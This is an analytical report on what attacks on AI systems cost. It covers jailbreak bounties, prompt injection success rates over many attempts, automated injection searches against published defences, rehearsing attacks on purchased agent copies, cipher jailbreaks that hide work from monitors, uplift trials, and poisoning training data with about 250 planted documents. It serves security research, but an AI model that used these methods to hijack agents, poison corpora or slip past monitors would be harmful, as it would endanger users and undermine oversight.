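An unclaimed bounty is weak evidence that an attack is expensive. People who hunt bounties for money face the same profit condition as criminals, so someone with a 10 per cent chance of winning $50,000 should spend no more than $5,000 on trying. If the programme pays only the first winner, competition lowers that chance further. Skilled people may therefore not try, even when the attack would cost far less than $50,000 to develop. The rules can also exclude usable attacks. The two earlier OpenAI programmes required answers that did not trigger moderation,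 but a criminal may still be able to use an answer that does, if it arrives before the provider closes the account.

A claimed bounty is more informative because it proves that someone could do the work and was willing to do it for a chance at the reward, but it does not measure their costs. Anthropic paid $55,000 after the public test in 2025, or about $15 per hour of the participants' combined time. Curiosity or reputation may have motivated many of them, and a criminal who had to hire equally skilled people would probably pay much more.

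Outsiders often cannot learn whether anyone has claimed a bounty. Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticise OpenAI and Anthropic for requiring participants in their weapons-related programmes to sign broad confidentiality agreements, and for grading submissions by private criteria. Some capable researchers may refuse to take part on those terms. They also note in the article that Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their reward programmes. Bounties therefore give no evidence of the price of a jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5, the two models that FAR.AI found easiest to break. Gleave heads FAR.AI, so the article is not an independent check on the leaderboard.

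A bounty can raise the price a criminal would have to pay for a jailbreak without changing the work needed to find it. Someone who can legally collect $50,000 has a reason to turn down a criminal's offer of $20,000. That reason disappears if the company rejects the person's application or disputes the finding.

Bounties also reward only discovery, so they do not show what it costs to reuse a jailbreak. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks separately scores how easily an attacker can obtain a technique and how much effort it then takes to use it. Discoverability scores range from zero for a jailbreak that took months of specialist work to the maximum for one that is already public.

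## Experiments on prompt injection and the number of attempts

Someone trying a jailbreak can keep sending requests and reading the replies until the answer is good enough or the provider closes the account, while a prompt injection attacker has to leave text in a web page, an email or a software package and wait for another person's agent to read it.

Some of the attacker's costs are therefore lower. An email costs almost nothing to send, the victim pays for the model's computation, and the attack itself doesn't require an account that the provider could close. Other costs are higher, because the attacker often cannot see whether the text worked, and each victim's agent may read it only once. The attacker also has to reach people whose agents hold something valuable, and there may be too few of them for the attack to be profitable.

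Defending an agent is also harder than defending a chatbot. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can defeat a jailbreak by refusing the request, but an agent has to ignore the hidden instruction and still use the text around it. An agent that stops whenever an email looks suspicious may prevent a theft, but it doesn't finish the user's work.

### Automated search against published defences

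Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks beat most of 12 published defences more than 90 per cent of the time, also recorded how many tries their prompt injections took. They tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which an agent reads messages, files and calendar entries. Each scenario combined a user's task with an attacker's goal. A helper model wrote eight versions of the injection at a time, and the agent ran on each one. A critic model then scored how close the agent had come to the attacker's goal, and the helper used the scores and the agent's output to write better versions. The search could run the agent up to 800 times per scenario.

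The table compares this search with the benchmark's own fixed text, for two of the models and three of the defences.

| Defence | Model | Fixed text | Search | Median runs to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| None | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Spotlighting | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | 46 |
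| PIGuard | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| MELON | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 71% | 110 |

The fixed text never worked on GPT-5 Mini, although the search hijacked the undefended model in three-quarters of the scenarios.

The medians exclude every scenario in which the search failed, so they understate how many runs it takes to attack the stronger model. With Spotlighting, the search failed on GPT-5 Mini in 53 per cent of scenarios. An attacker who could not predict which searches would fail, and continued each of those to the full 800 runs, would use about 900 runs on failures for every success. Stopping each search after 200 runs would reduce that to about 225, probably without losing many successes, because most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 runs.

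Some defences also greatly reduced performance on ordinary tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74 per cent of them with no defence, but only 39 per cent with PIGuard, a filter that tries to detect injected text.

Nasr and colleagues left out agents that commit to a plan before reading any outside text. Hidden instructions cannot change which actions such an agent takes, so in most of the scenarios the search would have failed however many attempts it made. These agents can do only a limited range of work, since many useful tasks depend on the contents of an email or web page.

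### What the contests add

The human contest in the same study had 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, including $8,000 for the winner and $200 for the shortest successful text on each challenge. Contestants submitted a text, watched the agent's reasoning and actions as it read, learned automatically whether the attack had worked, and tried again. The prize money averaged less than $40 for each of the more than 500 contestants, so, like the jailbreak bounties, it doesn't show what a criminal would have to pay.

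The researchers could compare people with the automated search in 29 scenarios. In each one, at least one contestant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent of them. However, most attackers do not have hundreds of people to help them. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75 per cent and the other two did worse than the search. A lone attacker might therefore do about as well with an automated search as with long practice, although the contestants did not put equal effort into every scenario.

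The success rate per submission was often much lower. Fewer than 1 per cent of submissions worked against GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, compared with 44 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Flash with the same defence. Nasr and colleagues warn that such averages understate what a skilled attacker can do, because they include attempts by beginners and repeated submissions of the same text.

The security company Gray Swan has run larger efforts of this kind. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a large public contest in indirect prompt injection. Their co-authors include people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes that test AI. Several of the same people described an earlier contest in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Public contests collect ideas from far more people than a company could reasonably hire, so they are good for establishing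 that an attack exists. They are less useful for estimating one attacker's costs, since nobody has to pay for all the failed submissions.

### Rehearsing on a purchased copy

An outsider attacking a victim's own agent could recreate few of the conditions in these experiments. Hardly anyone could get one person's assistant to read 800 versions of a message without somebody noticing, or see what the assistant did after each one. The search was also run with a known user request, whereas an outsider usually has to guess what the user will ask. When Nasr and colleagues attacked filters, they gave the search the filter's confidence score, which a victim's system would not send to an outsider.

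Their other main automated method required even more. It retrained the attacking model as it went, using 32 sessions of five tries for each target, and scored the tries partly by the probabilities the target assigned to particular words.

But the attacker can do most of this work before approaching the victim, because many people use the same few agents and anyone can buy or download a copy. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) recounts how four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. One team, Manifold Security, found that another browser extension could imitate a user's click and make Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, read the user's email, documents and calendar. This is a flaw in Claude for Chrome rather than a prompt injection, but a criminal could have looked for it in the same way, by installing the product.

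veganmosfet (2026), in *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code*, describes a small rehearsal of ten trials on Anthropic's coding agent. The user's request was only to summarise a code repository, yet the agent could end up running untrusted code without asking. In two of the trials it inspected the code more carefully and refused to run it, and in four the attack set off Anthropic's safety classifiers.

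Rehearsal need not cost much. At 10 cents per run, 800 runs cost $80. Replacing banned accounts, at the earlier assumed rate of one $5 account for every 50 suspicious runs, would add $80. The total of $160 is well within the $1,000 limit of RAND's lowest category of attacker, but it excludes the helper model and the labour of setting up the search.

Attackers can also learn how a defence works, because many defences are public. This knowledge may matter less than expected. The MELON defence runs the agent a second time with a harmless request and raises an alarm if the same actions appear in both runs. Against a Llama model with this defence, the search succeeded in 76 per cent of scenarios without information about how MELON worked and in 95 per cent with full details.

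A purchased copy still differs from the victim's agent. The victim may have connected other tools, written private instructions, or required confirmation before every payment. The company may filter its email before it reaches the agent, and the developer may update the model between the rehearsal and the attack. Each difference lowers the chance that a text rehearsed on the copy will work.

Rehearsal also helps only if success depends on the text rather than on luck. Suppose an attacker tries 100 versions and one works. If that version works almost every time an agent reads it, the attacker can expect it to succeed against a victim who will read it only once. If it would work again in only one of 100 readings, the attacker has gained almost nothing. The attacker can tell which is true by testing the successful version a few more times before using it.

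### One attempt, ten or a hundred

Developers publish test results for new models in system cards. Some of Anthropic's cards give the success rate of prompt injection after several attempts, which can completely change the verdict on a model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the figures for Opus 4.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports those for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and the coding results for Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the figures after 15 attempts, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives those for GPT-5.6 Sol.

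| Model and test | One attempt | 10 or 15 attempts | 100 or 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% (10) | 63% (100) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | – | – | 0% (200) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | – | 78.6% (200) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen, with safeguards | – | – | 57.1% (200) |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding, no safeguards | 7.03% | – | – |
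| Claude Opus 4.8, coding, with safeguards | 2.09% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8, general Gray Swan test | – | 5.5% (15) | – |
| Claude Opus 5, general Gray Swan test | – | 2.0% (15) | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's indirect injection tests | 3.77% | – | – |

A company that accepted any attack success rate below 5 per cent would approve Opus 4.5 if it measured success within one attempt, but reject it if it measured success within ten. The setting matters just as much. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a screen, an attack usually succeeded within 200 attempts. The rows come from different tests and attack tools, so they do not show that Opus 4.8 was worse than Opus 4.6 at resisting prompt injection while coding.

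As with repeated jailbreak attempts, the later columns can't be calculated from the first, because some scenarios may be much harder than others. If every attempt had the same, independent chance of success, the figure for Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts would have been 99 per cent, not 63.

OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is an average over individual attempts, and TechRepublic notes that it is not the probability of a breach in real use. The rate after 100 attempts could be from 3.77 to 98 per cent, depending on how evenly the risk is spread across scenarios.

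Allowing more attempts can even reverse the safety ranking of two models. For example, one model might obey a hidden instruction 1 per cent of the time in every scenario, while another always obeys in 5 per cent of scenarios and never in the rest. The first model looks five times safer after one attempt, but after 100 attempts, attackers would have hijacked it in 63 per cent of scenarios and the second model in only 5 per cent.

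The number of attempts matters less for models that almost never fail. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, by hugobowne, summarises results for Claude Mythos Preview on 19 scenarios. The attack success rate was 0.1 per cent at the first attempt and still close to zero after 100. The Decoder reports no successful attacks on the Opus 5 browser agent in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios are typical, the rule of three implies that the same attacks would succeed in at most about 2.3 per cent of similar ones.

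These are large improvements, but some outside attacks still succeed against models with good benchmark scores. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result so far on Gray Swan's injection benchmark. veganmosfet still diverted Fable 5 in Claude Code within ten trials, but judged it probably more robust than Opus 4.8.

Both companies have since released newer models. Anthropic announced its latest two in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks. That improvement does not necessarily extend to prompt injection, where the harmful instructions come from a third party rather than the user.

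### Thousands of injections, few ideas

A large number of attempts is reassuring only if the attempts differ. He, Wang and colleagues compared two automated tools that generate injections, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith hijacked a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, in 69 per cent of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful injections. RL-Hammer hijacked it in 33 per cent and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained the model separately to resist each collection and attacked both versions in ways they had not seen, with up to 250 tries per task for two of the three attacks. The worst of these attacks hijacked the version trained on the larger collection in 47.5 per cent of tasks, compared with 27.5 per cent for the version trained on the smaller collection.

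The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few successful tricks, such as telling the agent that it had already finished the user's task. Both tools rewarded variety but measured it by wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. When He, Wang and colleagues sorted the injections by strategy instead, new strategies soon stopped appearing in both collections.

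The evidence that a larger collection can be worse is weaker than it appears from the headline figures. Zorz (2026) explains in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the test had only 40 tasks, chosen because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected model. The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of four comparisons, but in two of those three the difference was only one or two tasks. Both of those comparisons used a Llama model, for which the collections were almost the same size (1,783 and 1,671). Repetition also affected both tools, so it does not fully explain why one did worse. It is safer to conclude that thousands of extra injections brought no clear benefit.

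The team's own tool, which gives an extra reward for new strategies, produced stronger defences. Ready-made injections succeeded less than 0.5 per cent of the time on average against two small models trained with the tool. Attackers who could rewrite their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10 per cent of the 40 difficult tasks.

Most earlier tools were built mainly to achieve a high success rate with few queries, according to *AutoPI* (2026), so their developers had little reason to look for variety. *PIAtlas*, a 2026 survey of prompt injection, sorts injections into six classes by how attackers construct them, and recommends counting the classes tested rather than the prompts. This proposal still needs a controlled test, but it would at least stop a developer from counting 7,000 rewordings of one trick as 7,000 attempts.

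### Matching the number of attempts to the deployment

For an agent that browses the public web, the most useful figure is the success rate on a single reading, using text that the testers have already tried hundreds of times on other copies of the agent. An attacker who plants a page can reach many agents with the same text, but each may visit only once. At a success rate of 0.1 per cent, 100,000 visits would produce 100 hijacked agents, though only some would have access to anything worth stealing. Injections have already been found on live websites, and an attacker who can see which version of a page brings in money can keep improving it.

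For company email, studies should instead measure the chance that at least one of 10 to 100 varied attempts succeeds. The attacker may need to hijack only one assistant at the target company, but the security team might notice any failed message. Sending the same message to more employees can also help. If it has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of working on each of 200 employees' assistants, there is a 63 per cent chance that it will work on at least one. If the assistants are set up identically, they may all react the same way, and the attacker then needs to change the message rather than send it to more people. The lower end of the range is reasonable for a company that blocks senders after a few suspicious messages.

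Tests of coding agents that read outside packages need the most attempts. Programmers run these agents many times a day, the same package can reach thousands of projects, and each new release gives the attacker another chance. The attacker can also practise on the same agent beforehand, and code that runs on a victim's machine can notify the attacker that the attack worked. Two hundred attempts, as in the Opus 4.6 test, is therefore a sensible minimum. If 200 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1.5 per cent, and at that rate a package that agents read 10,000 times would lead to 150 successful attacks.

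## Experiments on what a successful jailbreak yields

Jailbreaking a chatbot yields only text, which is worth something to the attacker if it is correct and they can act on it, whereas an agent that obeys a hidden instruction to make a payment gives the attacker money immediately. Attack success rates and API fees give little information about the gain, *G*, in Herley's profit condition.

### Wrong answers from jailbroken models

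Answers to dangerous questions are hard to grade because few people know whether instructions for a weapon would work, and nobody can responsibly test them. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They told some Llama 3.1 models in the system prompt not to answer biology or mathematics questions, and trained others to refuse them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school mathematics problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, which triggered the model's existing safety training. They then applied eight jailbreaks and graded the answers.

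They define the jailbreak tax as the share of accuracy that a jailbreak destroys:

tax = (*A*₀ − *A*₁) / *A*₀

Here *A*₀ is the accuracy of the original model, before refusal training, and *A*₁ is the accuracy of the jailbroken model on the questions it answers. Because *A*₁ excludes refusals, the tax measures answer quality separately from the attack success rate.

The largest drop in accuracy in any test was 92 per cent, on mathematics. The rewriting attack PAIR cut the 70-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy on school mathematics by 91 per cent, from about 94 correct answers in 100 to about eight. PAIR and TAP got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99 per cent of the time, but its accuracy fell by up to 26 per cent.

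Accuracy barely changed when the researchers instead retrained the model to answer again, or filled the prompt with examples of a model answering forbidden questions. The second method, called many-shot jailbreaking, worked on fewer than 20 per cent of the biology questions in one test, so an attacker would get good answers, but only to a minority of questions. Across the eight attacks, Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often a jailbreak worked and how much it reduced accuracy.

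Wrong answers hinder attackers most when the attackers cannot recognise them. Someone who asks for malicious code can run it, see that it fails and ask again, but someone who follows a faulty laboratory procedure may lose weeks before noticing and may never learn which step was wrong.

### Why the tax no longer protects strong models

For most attacks, Nikolić and colleagues found the jailbreak tax about as high on a Llama model with 405 billion parameters as on one with 8 billion. A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that the tax shrank sharply as Anthropic's Claude models improved. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, applied 28 jailbreaks to five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly on biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from bounty hunters and professional red-teamers. For each jailbreak, the researchers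 tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best result, as a patient attacker would.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers without a jailbreak and the average over all 28 jailbreaks. Opus 4.6 ran at its maximum reasoning setting.

| Questions | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, normal | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64.6 | 39.1 | 92.4 | 87.3 |
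| Hazardous biology (WMDP Bio) | 82.2 | 55.1 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 47.9 | 32.7 | 71.9 | 67.4 |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 53.7 | 37.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| DNA cloning (CloningScenarios) | 57.6 | 39.7 | 97.0 | 73.2 |

On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1 per cent of its accuracy (20.4 percentage points) and Opus 4.6 lost 7.7 per cent (7.1 points). Most of the loss for Opus 4.6 came from the cloning questions, and without them its average loss would be about 3.5 per cent. The loss also depends on the reasoning setting. The paper's figures imply that Opus 4.6 loses about 11 per cent with ordinary reasoning.

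Much of the improvement came from better decoding of ciphers. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks hide the request in a cipher, such as Morse code or a string of emoji, and a weak model often fails to decode the question, before its knowledge of biology matters. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

The two papers conflict less than they appear to. PAIR and TAP, the attacks that caused the heaviest losses in 2025, use a second model to rewrite the request, and none of the 28 jailbreaks does this. PAIR might still ruin a strong model's answers, but an attacker can use a different attack.

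For the same reason, the average over 28 jailbreaks is a poor guide to how much accuracy a capable attacker would lose. Most of the 28 almost never got past Anthropic's current filters. Some elaborate ciphers did so more than half the time but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack from the UK AI Security Institute, got past the filters on 92 to 100 per cent of harmful biology prompts and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2 per cent. Attackers who have to rely on clumsy methods therefore still lose accuracy, but those who can develop or obtain the best method lose hardly any.

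Even a jailbreak with a noticeable tax can be worth using on a strong model. On all five sets of questions, jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored higher on average than Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop relying on the tax when arguing that a model is safe.

Small losses in accuracy can still add up over a long task. Suppose a procedure needs ten correct answers, the model normally gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, and the attacker cannot spot mistakes. The chance of getting all ten right is 35 per cent without a jailbreak. A jailbreak tax of 7.7 per cent reduces it to 16 per cent, and a tax of 33.1 per cent reduces it to 0.6 per cent.

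Losses were heavier in a preliminary test on longer tasks. Zhu and colleagues gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to an agent built on a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training. Nine jailbreaks reduced its scores by 40 per cent on average, although one simple cipher reduced them by only 1.7 per cent. To hide from a monitor, an agent using a cipher has to write all its working in that cipher, but these agents lapsed into plain text in roughly a quarter to three-quarters of their turns. The researchers tried only one way of adapting the jailbreaks to agents, so a determined attacker might lose much less performance.

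### Expected Harm and the cost of acting on an answer

A correct answer is of little use to someone who lacks the equipment or skill to follow it. Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, propose weighting the severity of a harmful answer by the chance that the user carries it out:

expected harm = severity × P(execution | model response)

They assume this probability falls as execution cost rises. Execution cost covers the expertise, equipment, time and legal difficulty of acting on the answer. A language model scored each request's severity and execution cost on scales that run up to 5, and people checked a sample of the cost scores.

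Models refused most reliably when the answer would be hardest to act on. For requests of middling severity (level 3), one of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models gave harmful help 34 per cent of the time in the cheapest category and never in the most expensive. Yet the harmful requests real users make are mostly cheap to carry out. Harmful prompts in two large collections of real conversations averaged cost scores of 1.35 and 1.13, while those in four standard test sets scored about one and a half times as high. Developers who tune a model to these test sets may therefore neglect the harmful requests it receives most often.

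The paper also illustrates that a success rate can be a poor measure of what an attacker gains. On one test set, a small Llama model complied with 28 per cent of plain harmful requests but gave useful answers to only 5 per cent. When the researchers split each request into parts with lower cost scores, the share of useful answers rose to 63 per cent. Splitting a request makes the answer easier to obtain without lowering the cost of carrying out the complete plan.

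A severity score capped at 5 can badly misrank rare catastrophes. Suppose a fraud would cost its victim $1,000 and has a 10 per cent chance of happening once the model helps, while a biological attack would cause $1 trillion of damage and has a one-in-a-million chance. The expected losses are $100 and $1 million. If the fraud's severity is 1 and the attack's is 5, multiplying by probability gives expected harm scores of 0.1 and 0.000005. The fraud scores 20,000 times higher, although its expected loss is 10,000 times smaller. Developers could measure severity in lives or dollars instead, but the result would then depend heavily on a tiny probability that nobody can estimate well. Refusing to help with the threats that are most expensive to carry out may be reasonable if those threats could also kill millions.

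The formula also leaves out what the person could have done without the model. Chen and colleagues give a random stabbing as an example of a severe harm with a low execution cost, but someone who wants to stab a stranger hardly needs a chatbot. To measure uplift, we have to subtract the chance of success without help:

expected harm added = severity × [P(execution | model response) − P(execution | no model response)]

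Researchers can estimate how much access to a model changes what people achieve by giving some people access, withholding it from others, and comparing the two groups' results. They cannot get this difference from a language model's cost scores.

### Novices in the laboratory

By early 2025, test results suggested that the difference might be large. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

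The largest laboratory trial found a much smaller effect. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory to complete tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent).

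The models may still have helped. In the cell culture task, 68.8 per cent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also got further through most of the procedures. The researchers combined all the tasks in an analysis they devised after seeing the results, and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

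Far fewer people finished than the researchers had expected, so the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence. Its result is reasonable evidence against a huge effect from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence against a moderate one. The models ran without their safety classifiers, so the trial roughly measures what these novices would have gained from a jailbreak that took no money or effort and did not degrade the models' answers.

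The study by Hong and colleagues also allows a rough estimate of the execution cost that remains after a jailbreak. The group with models had about 12,000 hours of laboratory time and produced four completions, or one per 3,000 hours. At an assumed $20 an hour, a group that recruited similar novices would pay about $60,000 in wages per completion, more than 200 times FAR.AI's average of $278 for a jailbreak of Gemini 3.1 Pro. A real attacker would also have to obtain the materials and set up a laboratory, which Hong and colleagues did for their participants.

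Bad advice was also a barrier, according to *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), although many commentators had taken the result to mean that hands-on skill was the main one. In the cloning task, the original analysis counted 56 people with models as having requested the right DNA fragments, but only 12 produced the correct DNA. Laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 people had used both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore have been as high as 41 per cent rather than 21, although people who made the right choices may also have been better in the laboratory.

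Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. Hong and colleagues' estimate is therefore probably too low for current models, but finding out by how much would require another trial. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. Even a doubling of that risk could matter more than a large rise in petty fraud.

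Models helped much more when the work was entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied ten people without a science background and 47 with scientific and programming experience. The first group alternated between working with and without models, while each person in the second group worked only one way. Accuracy was about 5 per cent without models and just over 17 per cent with them, or roughly three and a half times as high. The paper describes people with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio.

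On one virology task, participants with models did no better than those without. Everyone had received the key research paper, so on other tasks the models may have helped mainly by finding information. About 90 per cent of the participants with models showed no sign of difficulty with the safeguards. Jailbreaking may therefore take no effort for such tasks, although test questions are less likely to trigger a filter than an open request for a weapon. Zhang and colleagues show that models can supply expert knowledge to novices, but they do not show that novices could use it in a laboratory.

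### From helping hackers to doing the hacking

Hacking needs no laboratory, so a good answer should be easier to act on. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial with 157 participants, run from September 2025 to January 2026. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned it to learn how much models help people below expert level. The difference between participants with and without AI was not statistically significant, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges even with AI. Access to a chatbot did not make these participants capable hackers, but the trial could have missed a small benefit.

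That result was outdated within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (June 2026) compared AI agents with human performance and concluded that the AI available in April made hacking abilities much more widely accessible than the 2025 models had, even to people without special expertise. According to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), two OpenAI models have since completed the AI Security Institute's hardest test, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research.

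A trial of people asking a chatbot for advice can miss most of this change. Participants in the RAND trial had to understand the advice and carry it out, whereas an agent can do much of the work itself. With a jailbroken agent, an attacker may be able to carry out some attacks for the price of running the model, without months of training. A would-be biological attacker with an equally capable model would still have to do physical work such as growing the cells.

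## Experiments on training data, model weights, private data and hardware

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are messages sent to a deployed model. Other attackers tamper with the model's training data, edit a copy of its weights, extract secrets from it, or interfere with the machine it runs on. What they need varies widely. Anyone with a browser can post a comment that ends up in training data, but corrupting a processor's memory requires running code on the same processor as the victim.

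| Attack | Access needed | Cost | Who could afford it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planting a backdoor in training data | Web pages that a developer collects | 250 documents for a simple effect, perhaps far more for a useful one | Individuals could plant text, but the result is uncertain | Serious for agents, so check their actions |
| Removing refusals from an open-weight model | A downloaded copy | One processor and a few hundred prompts | Almost anyone | Assume that it will happen |
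| Extracting one layer of a commercial model | An API that reveals token probabilities | Under $20 in 2024 | Almost anyone | Low value, and providers have restricted the access |
| Testing whether a record was in the training data | Similar data and many reference models | About $67,000 in computing for 100 small models | Well-funded groups | More useful for audits than for crime |
| Extracting memorised text | Ordinary queries | About $200 for 10,000 passages in 2023 | Almost anyone | Test for it before release |
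| Corrupting a processor's memory | Code running on the victim's processor | Rental and specialist labour | Experts who can get onto the right machine | A concern for clouds that share processors |
| Slowing down a shared service | Ordinary accounts | Under $1 in fees against one processor | Individuals, against small services | Limit each customer's use |

### Poisoning by count

The first well-known cost estimate for poisoning web-scale data was based on buying expired domains that image datasets still listed. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that $60 a year would buy control of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. In a private simulation, they replaced 1,000 images from domains that would have cost $1,000 in total, and the resulting model mislabelled a chosen picture 60 per cent of the time. Both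 sums are within the budget of RAND's lowest category of attacker.

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had used the attack on two of the datasets and found none. They warned the maintainers, who then added a check to six of the ten datasets studied. The check compares each downloaded file with a fingerprint of the original, which blocks the $60 attack but doesn't help if the page was already poisoned when the dataset's makers first collected it.

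The most important result for language models is that an attacker may need about the same number of poisoned documents whatever the model's size. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour (here, producing gibberish) that appears only when the input contains a trigger phrase. The backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

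Earlier studies assumed an attacker who controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. Their 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the model's training data. For a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 0.1 per cent would be about six million documents, while a fixed count would still be 250. Collecting more text therefore does not increase the number of documents an attacker must poison, and it gives the attacker more pages on which to plant them.

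A model can easily learn to produce gibberish, and few criminals could profit from making it do so. Souly and colleagues did not test whether this backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They also poisoned the smaller datasets used for fine-tuning to make a model comply with harmful requests, and again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage. Outsiders usually have much less access to fine-tuning data.

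### Getting poison into the corpus

Developers do not train on every page that a crawler finds. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would get through the whole process:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(text extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

Comments appeared on 3.4 per cent of about 182,000 crawled pages. Text-extraction software kept 71.9 per cent of simulated comments, and 5.5 per cent of the resulting pages passed a public set of filters for language and quality. Multiplying these three rates gives 0.13 per cent, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the corpus.

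However, attackers can see which pages take comments and ignore the rest. Their chance of success then rises to about 4 per cent, so they would need only about 6,300 comments. If each cost 10 cents in accounts and software, the total would be about $630.

This price could be much too low. The researchers posted nothing on real websites, where moderators and spam filters would remove many comments. The figure of 250 also comes from documents averaging 1,680 tokens. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them contain far less poison.

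Poison made by activists has already reached public training data. Some opponents of AI run tools that feed endless or faulty text to web crawlers, the programs that collect text from websites. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 564 distinct documents from three sites running such tools among the pages collected in the first half of 2026 by Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use. One page from an earlier crawl had also entered FineWeb, a dataset prepared for training. Most of the 564 documents were nonsense intended to waste a crawler's time, and only 14 came from Poison Fountain, a service designed to damage models. These figures do not show that the activists have changed any model.

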